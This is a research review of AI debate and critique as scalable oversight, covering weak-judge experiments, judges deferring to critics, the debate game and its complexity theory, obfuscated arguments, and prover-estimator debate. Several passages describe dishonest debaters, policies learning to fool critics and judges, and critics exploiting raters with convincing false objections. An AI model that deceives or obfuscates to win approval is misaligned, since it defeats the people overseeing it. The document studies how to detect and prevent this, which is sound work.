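Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weak model labels a stronger model's answers more accurately when it reads a critique. They used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to produce one exact output grid. The judge always saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

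Elasky and colleagues call their format proposer-critic debate, and the same model wrote both the answer and the critique. The format is less adversarial than ordinary debate because the critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and both participants could be right. The judge saw either the answer alone, the answer with the answering model's defence (open consultancy), the answer with one critique, or the answer and critique followed by rebuttals from both sides (full debate). The experiments used only prompting, with no training.

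The scores below are macro-F1. The first four columns come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June follow-up. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of the critics' right and wrong verdicts, and shows what the critic's own verdict would have scored as the label.

| Task | Answering model and critic / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
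|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

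Full debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the Gemini models, 15.7 with the Claude models and 14.0 with the larger Qwen pair. With the other two pairs, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points. Neither was distinguishable from zero, but the experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points.

The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the answering model's defence and to work through the code itself, and the smaller Qwen judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs in correct programs. In one case, it described data corruption that a line of the program explicitly prevented, and it overruled the answering model and the critic, both of which were correct. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the judge's performance without a critic improved and the gain from debate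 fell to 7.3 points. The gains on the three successful pairings therefore ranged from about 7 to 16 points.

A better judge shrank the gain further. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, under the original prompt, the score for the answer alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while the score with a critique stayed at about 0.85. The critique added less than five points, instead of more than 18. A large reported gain may therefore come from a weak judge or a poor prompt as much as from a good critic.

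### Which errors the critique prevented

Compared with consultancy, debate reduced false positives by 7.3 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Claude, while false negatives changed by less than three points. Elasky and colleagues count these errors as a share of all answers. The usual false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and it fell further, from roughly 61% to 33% for Qwen, 49% to 22% for Gemini and 70% to 47% for Claude.

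Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because hearing only a defence made the judges more inclined to approve. A developer who already shows the judge only the answer needs to know whether adding one critique improves on that. For Qwen and Gemini, a critique also reduced false positives relative to showing the answer alone. For Claude Opus 4.5, they rose from 16.0% to 19.2% of all answers. Without the critique, Opus had been too strict, rejecting many correct grids for puzzles it couldn't solve itself. The critique led it to accept most of them, and its false negatives fell from 21.0% to 0.8%.

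The training signal still improved. *J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, rose from 0.25 to 0.50. But the result would have disappointed a developer who added the critic specifically to stop the judge from approving wrong answers.

In one of the code transcripts, a critique worked as intended. A program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critique, the Qwen judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved the program. The critic pointed out that the program's check for impossible totals was too lenient. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program would accept 3. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried a new input and rejected the program, which failed six of its ten hidden tests.

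Rebuttals added nothing measurable to the first critique. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. Elasky and colleagues estimate that, excluding the cost of generating answers, judging a programming problem costs about 1.6 cents with the larger Qwen judge alone, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with full debate. For labelling answers, one independent critique is usually better value than full debate. Rebuttals might still matter when the models are trained on the outcome, which the experiment didn't test.

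### When a critique helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critique helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of accepting and summarising them.

The table supports the first condition. In the three successful pairings, the critic's own verdicts scored 12 to 20 points above the judge's. With the smaller Qwen pair, the critic was less than a point ahead, and with gpt-oss it was behind. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where the critique was useless, so this advantage alone isn't enough.

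For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read sampled transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the code or testing a rule against the examples. Among correct verdicts, the successful judges had checked in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% of cases when it saw the answer alone, but only 16% when it also had a critique. For the small Qwen judge, the share fell from 61% to 25%.

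On a programming problem about blocking points on a grid, for example, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which it credited the program with a special case for zero. The program had no such case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held on the same three pairings and failed on the same two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough, or whether both just reflect more capable models. Every critic also came from the same family as its judge. A reader of the June follow-up pointed out that models from one family may understand each other's arguments unusually well and also miss the same errors. No human checked Claude's labels of the judges' behaviour, although the drop from 67% to 16% is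 too large to be only labelling noise.

The same discussion included the objection that macro-F1 tends to favour a judge that approves and rejects in balanced numbers, even if it is guessing. The authors recalculated the results with *J*, which is zero for any guesser, and the gains remained. They also reported plain accuracy, which was higher with debate than with consultancy by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Claude and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair.

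### The mathematics results

The June follow-up added more than 700 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Elasky and colleagues report that debate now helped on five of eight combinations of models and subject, including gpt-oss on mathematics, again with consultancy as the baseline. The result is less encouraging when the baseline is the judge's scores without any defence of the answer.

| Mathematics pairing | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
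|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In all three pairings, the judge did worse after seeing the answering model's defence of its answer, so even an unhelpful critique looked good by comparison. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with a critique than with the answer alone, by about seven points. The gpt-oss judge did best with the answer alone. The mathematics results therefore extend the benefit of critiques to a third subject for one pairing, and they are also a reason not to show a judge an unopposed defence.

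### Judges who defer

The follow-up also gives reason to doubt that good judges check what critics tell them. Elasky and colleagues compared the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, on questions the critic got right and questions it got wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, it fell from 0.903 to 0.564. They conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgment, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping".

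Questions that defeat a critic are probably harder than average, which explains some of the drop. But the large Qwen judge had written out its own checks in nearly all the correct verdicts the team reviewed, so written checks don't guarantee that the judge will notice when a critic is wrong. The first table gives similar evidence. On every successful pairing, the judge with a critique scored within three points of the critic's own verdict, so it had gained the critic's accuracy and added little of its own.

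A judge that defers to a better-informed critic isn't doing harm in itself, but it lets the critic determine the reward. The critic is about as capable as the policy and may be a copy of it, while the developer chose the weaker judge because they had some reason to trust it. If the judge only repeats the critic's opinion, a policy that learns to fool the critic will also fool the judge.

Pradhan and Goley (2026) found a similar weakness in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a customer-retention rate. One source supported its estimate with an impossibly narrow margin of error. When asked to review that claim alone, the models identified the flaw 95% to 100% of the time in the retention example. When they had to weigh all four sources, the false statistics increased the source's influence by about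 74% as much as valid statistics did. Some models noted in their reasoning that the margin looked suspicious but still relied on the source.

Telling the models to check the statistics made some of them more sceptical in general. Given a checklist of the exact tests to apply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much less weight to the impossible statistics, but also less to valid ones. The sources in this experiment weren't criticising an answer, so the result may not fully apply to critiques. Still, a prompt that tells the judge to distrust the critic could easily make it dismiss good critiques as well as bad ones, much as the sceptical prompt led the Qwen judge to reject correct programs.

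### False alarms and missed faults

The critic models in Elasky and colleagues' study objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of all cases on puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. A judge can check an invented grid rule against several worked examples, but an invented account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run it. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. When the answering model pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its trace.

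False alarms become a larger share of a critic's objections as the policy improves. The larger Qwen critic objected to about 73% of wrong programs and 5% of correct ones. With 74% of the programs correct, about 15% of its objections were false alarms. If the policy improved to 95% correct and the critic's rates stayed the same, more than half of its objections would be false alarms. A judge who had learned to trust the critic early in training would then start marking down correct programs.

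Missed faults were still more common than false alarms in every pairing. The Claude critic approved about half of the wrong puzzle answers, and the larger Qwen critic approved about a quarter of the wrong programs. In the reviewed cases, the critic nearly always accepted the answering model's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that instead of the problem itself. A wrong answer with a plausible explanation can therefore mislead the critic in the same way as the judge. Training the policy for approval would presumably produce more such answers, but these experiments tested only policies without that training.

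### Critics rewarded for sounding convincing

A critic trained on people's ratings can learn to exploit its raters, just as the model it critiques can. If a rater can't tell whether an objection is true, the critic can earn a high rating with one that merely sounds expert. Inserting known bugs into the work under review only partly solves this problem. The rater can then check whether a critique found the inserted bug, but the critique may also make other claims that the rater can't check.

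This didn't obviously happen to CriticGPT. Reinforcement learning made it more cautious. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search for longer critiques, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT and sometimes missed more bugs. However, its raters were experienced programmers who knew of one real bug in most of the code and were told to favour accuracy and brevity. Training with raters who know less about the task would do much less to make critiques accurate.

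Rewarding a critic for changing the judge's verdict would be riskier, because a false objection that persuades the judge earns the same reward as a true one. Critics trained this way also need the safeguards of debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding objections that someone can test, such as a small input on which a program fails, and leaving the critic free to agree. A judge that can run the input also has less need to defer to the critic.

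### A check to run before relying on a critic

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using it to assign rewards. Their two conditions, together with the evidence of rubber-stamping, lead to a procedure with four steps:

1. Collect the policy's answers to tasks like those in training, and establish which are correct.
2. Record the judge's verdict on each answer without a critique, and separately the critic's own verdict.
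3. Show the judge the critiques and record its new verdicts.
4. Separate out the answers that the critic misjudged, and compare the judge's verdicts on them with and without the critique.

The fourth step makes the recall figures easier to interpret. Answers that the critic misjudges tend to be hard, but they are equally hard with and without the critique, so any drop in recall comes from the critique.

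Suppose a developer has 200 answers, 120 right and 80 wrong. The critic wrongly flags 8 of the right answers and misses the fault in 24 of the wrong ones, so it misjudges 32 in all. The invented figures below show the judge working alone and three ways it might respond to the critiques.

| Source of the verdict | Right answers accepted (of 120) | Wrong answers accepted (of 80) | *J* | Correct on the 32 answers the critic misjudged |
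|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 108 | 48 | 0.30 | 14 |
| Critic's own verdict | 112 | 24 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Judge who ignores the critique | 108 | 48 | 0.30 | 14 |
| Judge who defers to it | 112 | 24 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Judge who checks it | 116 | 20 | 0.72 | 11 |

The critic is much better than the judge, so the first condition holds. If the judge ignores the critic, the developer has wasted the money spent on critiques. If the judge defers, *J* more than doubles, but the last column shows that the judge no longer catches any of the critic's mistakes. The developer could get the same reward for less money by using the critic's verdict directly, and should decide whether to trust that verdict on that basis. A judge that checks the critiques does better than either model alone, although bad critiques still lead it to get a few verdicts wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

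A sample with several hundred wrong answers would be safer. With only 80, a false-positive rate of 30% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the estimate for the 32 misjudged answers is even less certain.

Incorrect labels can also distort a judge's measured error rate. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% with the answer alone. They traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but its test was written to expect nine. Both models gave ten and the judge agreed, which was scored as an error. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

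The developer should also repeat the check as training changes the policy, and can use best-of-*N* selection as an early warning. If nobody can grade the tasks of interest, the check has to use easier tasks that somebody can grade. Sorting these easier tasks by difficulty would at least show whether the critic's lead over the judge grows or shrinks as they get harder.

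## How a debate is set up and why honesty is supposed to win

A critic sometimes objects to a correct answer, and a judge who can't check the objection needs the answering model to reply. That reply may be wrong too, so the critic should get another turn, and then the answering model again. In a debate, this exchange continues until one side has nothing useful left to say. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this exchange into a game for training models.

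### The rules

Two debaters, usually copies of one model, see the same question. The game has four steps:

1. Each debater states an answer. Both may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the debater who said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (the game is zero-sum), and reinforcement learning trains both debaters to win.

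People don't need to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but saw that two models could then collect the reward by agreeing on a consistent lie. Under a zero-sum reward, a debater instead gains by exposing the other's lie. Neither debater has to lie in this game, unlike in experiments that assign the debaters their sides.

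The paper's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might feel sure of Bali after the second statement, of Alaska after the third and of Bali again after the fourth. The debate should therefore end only when a debater has no reply that would change the judge's mind. A debater who switches answers loses, because if Alice responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, for example, she has conceded that Alaska was a poor choice.

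The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar loses to an equally strong opponent, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The opponent finds the lie, so the judge only has to recognise the refutation. The paper gives reasons to expect the claim to hold but treats it as an empirical question for each kind of task and judge.

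### One line of argument instead of all of them

The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point, objection and reply, which is usually far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path down the tree, and that path is informative because each debater picks the branch that most damages the other's case. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end, and the winner probably played better.

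For this to work, a debater has to lose if even one of their points is refuted, however many others they made. Competitive debating between people has nearly the opposite rule, since a team loses marks for leaving any argument unanswered. Judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one refuted point, and may still believe a debater's most moving point after the opponent has shown that another was misleading.

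Debaters also have to commit to a position early. In the paper's one experiment, two players revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Debate against a player assigned to lie raised this to 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% if it could switch to another digit during the game.

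### What the complexity result shows

Irving and colleagues studied which questions a judge could settle in principle by replacing the human with a fast algorithm, *H*, that reads the debate and outputs true or false. *H* is fast in the sense that its running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question *q*, such as the square or the cube, and not exponentially. Each extra turn in the debate lets the same judge settle a wider class of questions.

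| What the judge sees | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | *H*(*q*) is true | P |
| One statement, *x* | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true | NP |
| A statement and a reply, *y* | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true whatever *y* is | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of turns | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob can say | PSPACE |

The second row covers answers that are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku, and corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning with one model. The third row adds a critic. PSPACE, in the last row, contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes playing a turn-limited game of Go perfectly and simulating a deterministic physical process over exponentially many steps.

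The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. This assumes that the judge suits the problem and applies its rules without error, and that the players have unlimited computing power and always make their best move. The theorem doesn't show whether training can produce such players. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

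### Narrowing a long argument to one claim

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then splits her count for that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to check.

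| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so each of Alice's splits must contain another false count. She ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has done four additions and one primality test. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds.

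Irving and colleagues suggest that the same narrowing could settle a dispute about a proof in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first error is in a certain lemma, and the debaters narrow the dispute until they disagree about one inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't then attack an earlier step, because she has already said that this was the first error. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, with reason, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical and the opponent might miss it.

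### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out the fewest bits of the question and the debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They call this number the debate query complexity.

Their main method treats a computation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs:

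bits read ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates this comes to 23 bits, and for a trillion gates to 43. Alice's transcript grows with the computation, but the part the judge reads grows far more slowly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

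In the paper's practical example, an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries. That is the lower bound, since log₂ of a million is about 20, and the proven upper bound can be several times higher. If the circuit for checking the debate has *n*³ gates, the upper bound is 63 queries, which is still very little to read. But Bob must be able to spot one wrong gate among millions or trillions, and the proof assumes both players have unlimited computing power.

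### Human judges and imperfect players

People judge arguments partly by whether they already agree with the conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that Bob might have no way to correct a false belief the judge held before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about human judges, but much less about weak model judges.

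Some questions are also hard to narrow down. A conclusion may rest on many weak pieces of evidence, none of which settles it alone. In a simulation with random steps, Alice could choose each "random" outcome so that every step looked plausible but the final result was very improbable.

During training, two debaters might both learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Even if perfect players tell the truth, nearly perfect players might not. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly perfect players would sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but admitted that this was far from a solid argument.

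### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found several dishonest tactics and designed rules against them. One tactic was to use an ambiguous word early and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. Their remedy for model debaters is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes each statement, and the opponent may question that copy, which has no information about the later debate.

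Researchers found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which very few steps are flawed. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, and therefore no prime factors. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause problems in a real debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this kind.

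Their more general recipe works for any false claim *F*. The dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. The debater then splits each assertion into two in a similar way. After *k* rounds there are 2*ᵏ* steps, exactly one of which is false, and the dishonest debater needn't know which.

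With ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. For a 90% chance, the judge would have to check 922. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, finding no error in 20 checks raises the probability that it is sound only from 50% to 50.5%.

Bob can't help the judge by narrowing the dispute, because he has to guess which half contains the flaw at each of the ten splits. He reaches the false step once in 1,024 debates and loses the others, even though he is right about the conclusion. Training on those verdicts would teach the models to obfuscate. If the judge instead ruled against every long argument with a doubtful step somewhere, honest debaters would lose whenever the truth needed a long explanation.

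Spot checks do work on arguments with many flaws. If one step in ten were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one error about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for somebody to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

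The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. One had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which is difficult for a layperson.

One might let the honest debater argue that the other side's case is obfuscated. The reply in the discussion of the post was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that a feeling that an approach is "messy" is hard to defend in front of a judge. Barnes and Christiano showed that obfuscated arguments can be built for the physics problems they studied, but they didn't show how often these arguments would win or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

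The problem undercuts the complexity result, whose proof assumed that Bob could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano argue that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater can verify in full. This is a serious restriction because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an AI may reach an answer through a short computation while the version a human could check is too long for it to write out.

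### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for a protocol in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the task. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out all her reasoning, the other, Bob, points to one step, and a human judges only that step. A rater helping to train a model to draft contracts, for example, would read a few disputed sentences of each contract instead of all of it.

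Because people disagree, a fuller version uses probabilities. The paper imagines Alice reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a rater would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob thinks the estimate is wrong, he stops the debate there, and human raters decide whether the study has such a flaw. Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. The debaters generate any random numbers together so that Alice can't choose convenient outcomes.

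Small errors can still add up. If a task involves 1,000 judgments and Alice shifts each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, no single shift may be detectable, but together they could move the final answer by up to 100 points. The proof therefore needs a condition on the task, with a constant *K*:

change in the final probability < *K* × largest change in the probability of any one judgment.

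The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the task's length. If the answer depends on every step, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and this advantage disappears. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as printed has the judge draw about 20 million samples at the disputed step (taking its logarithm as natural). The constants in the paper's computer-checked version of the proof are different, and the theorem describes how the number of judgments scales, so the 20 million figure isn't an estimate of the work needed in practice.

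When human judgments are consistent, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When judgments are noisy, the honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time, and taking a majority vote over repeated debates raises that rate.

The protocol's main assumption is that a complete argument exists which people could check step by step if they had the time, and that the honest debater can write it out. Bob can then check every step himself, so Alice cannot hide a flaw. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding questions whose human-checkable arguments are too long to write. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and that those judgments may be noisy but aren't consistently wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these last two assumptions as open problems.

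### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers returned to the longer arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this version, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, only to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be right. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
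2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and it becomes the next claim to split.
4. They continue until they reach a claim that is simple enough to check directly.

Alice earns reward by showing that Bob's probabilities are off. Bob can assign each step of the 1,024-step argument a probability of about 99.9%, which is correct on average. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't steer the debate to a step where Bob is badly wrong. Bob can consider every step very likely and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on all of them being true.

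A dishonest Bob could treat a sound argument the same way. The protocol therefore requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims mustn't change the verdict on the main claim. As an illustration, if a conclusion needs all 1,024 steps of an argument to be true and the steps are independent, it has a 36% chance of being true when each step is 99.9% likely and a 90% chance when each is 99.99% likely. That argument is unstable, because the verdict depends on a difference that nobody could reliably judge. An argument from ten independent pieces of evidence, any seven of which would be enough, is stable, because its conclusion is 98.7% likely when each piece is 90% likely to hold and still 98.2% likely when each is 89% likely. The paper's own example is a change to a program, for which Alice must supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works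 even if Bob has doubts about each test.

An honest prover can always win with a stable argument made up of solvable subproblems. An honest estimator needs only about as much computation as a dishonest prover to win on average, even when the prover's argument is obfuscated. The protocol rejects unstable arguments.

This makes the protocol safer, but it also means rejecting some true answers. Alice needs only one stable argument, but the guarantee for honest provers depends on her finding it. The physics debates suggest that she sometimes couldn't. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments could also be long, and that an error in any one of their many steps might undermine them.

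### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues had used. Both players started from the same small Llama model, which had one billion parameters in the main runs and three or eight billion in others. Stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims in place of a human. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the squared error of its probabilities after every round of debates, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

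Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative in the main runs and stayed near zero in the larger ones. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned probabilities close to 50% to nearly everything, even though it could read the passage. The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

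Guan and Hou conclude that models don't automatically learn from the protocol's incentives, and that the failures are structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment can't show that the failures are structural. In the main runs, the prover stayed almost identical to the model it started from, so it never learned to respond to the incentives. The models were also small, the debates were shallow, and nobody measured obfuscation. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the theory. The results do show that the theory's starting conditions, a calibrated estimator and a prover that can break a claim into sensible parts, don't hold automatically.

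Those conditions would matter greatly to a developer who wanted to rely on debate as evidence of safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use. According to Guan and Hou, the paper proposes fine-tuning a pretrained model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements, but doesn't build or test such a process.

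A high win rate would not be enough to meet those requirements, because a model can win most of its debates against a weak opponent. The developer would need evidence that no stronger opponent could expose it. Doubly-efficient debate would also require showing that the model can write out full arguments for its answers, and prover-estimator debate would require showing that the answers have stable arguments. The judges would have to be right about the small claims where debates end. No training run reaches perfect play, so the developer would also need grounds to believe that a nearly optimal debater is honest, which Irving and colleagues only hoped was true.

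## What debate does for human and model judges

The proofs behind debate assume that the judge answers small questions correctly. Experiments with real judges test this assumption, usually by having existing models argue assigned sides and counting how often the judge picks the correct one. Because these debaters were not trained to win debates, the results show how well an argument between two models informs a judge, but not what happens once the models are rewarded for winning.

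### Reading tests with a hidden text

The early results look contradictory. Carro and colleagues recount that Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried one- and two-turn debates on the QuALITY reading questions, with judges who lacked full access to the text. The debates didn't make the judges more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) then found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

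In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid the text from the judges and used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. For each turn, it wrote 16 candidate arguments and submitted the best one. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive. Human judges outperformed model judges in consultancy, ordinary debate and a version of debate where the judge could ask questions between rounds. However, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave little or no gain on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge.

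Hidden information accounts for much of this split. A judge without the text starts near chance, and the debater arguing for the correct answer can presumably find better quotations, which would explain why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The 2022 results don't fit this explanation, since the judges lacked information and still didn't improve, but those debates may have been too short to supply it.

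### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues relied on gaps in the judges' knowledge instead of hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

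The team was mainly interested in prior beliefs. Each participant first chose between two opposing general claims, such as whether or not people have built reliable supersonic aircraft, and the team balanced the groups so that roughly half held the false belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Each person judged only one debate and agreed not to look anything up. The team recruited about 690 people through the survey site Prolific and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too fast.

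In the table, "misinformed" judges are those who began with the false general belief. The last row covers people who read a debate on one question and then answered a related one.

| Condition | People | Accuracy, before → after | Misinformed judges | Other judges | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 58 → 68 |
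| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 73.2% → 70.7% | 53 → 57 |

The 16-point gain from debate remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate.

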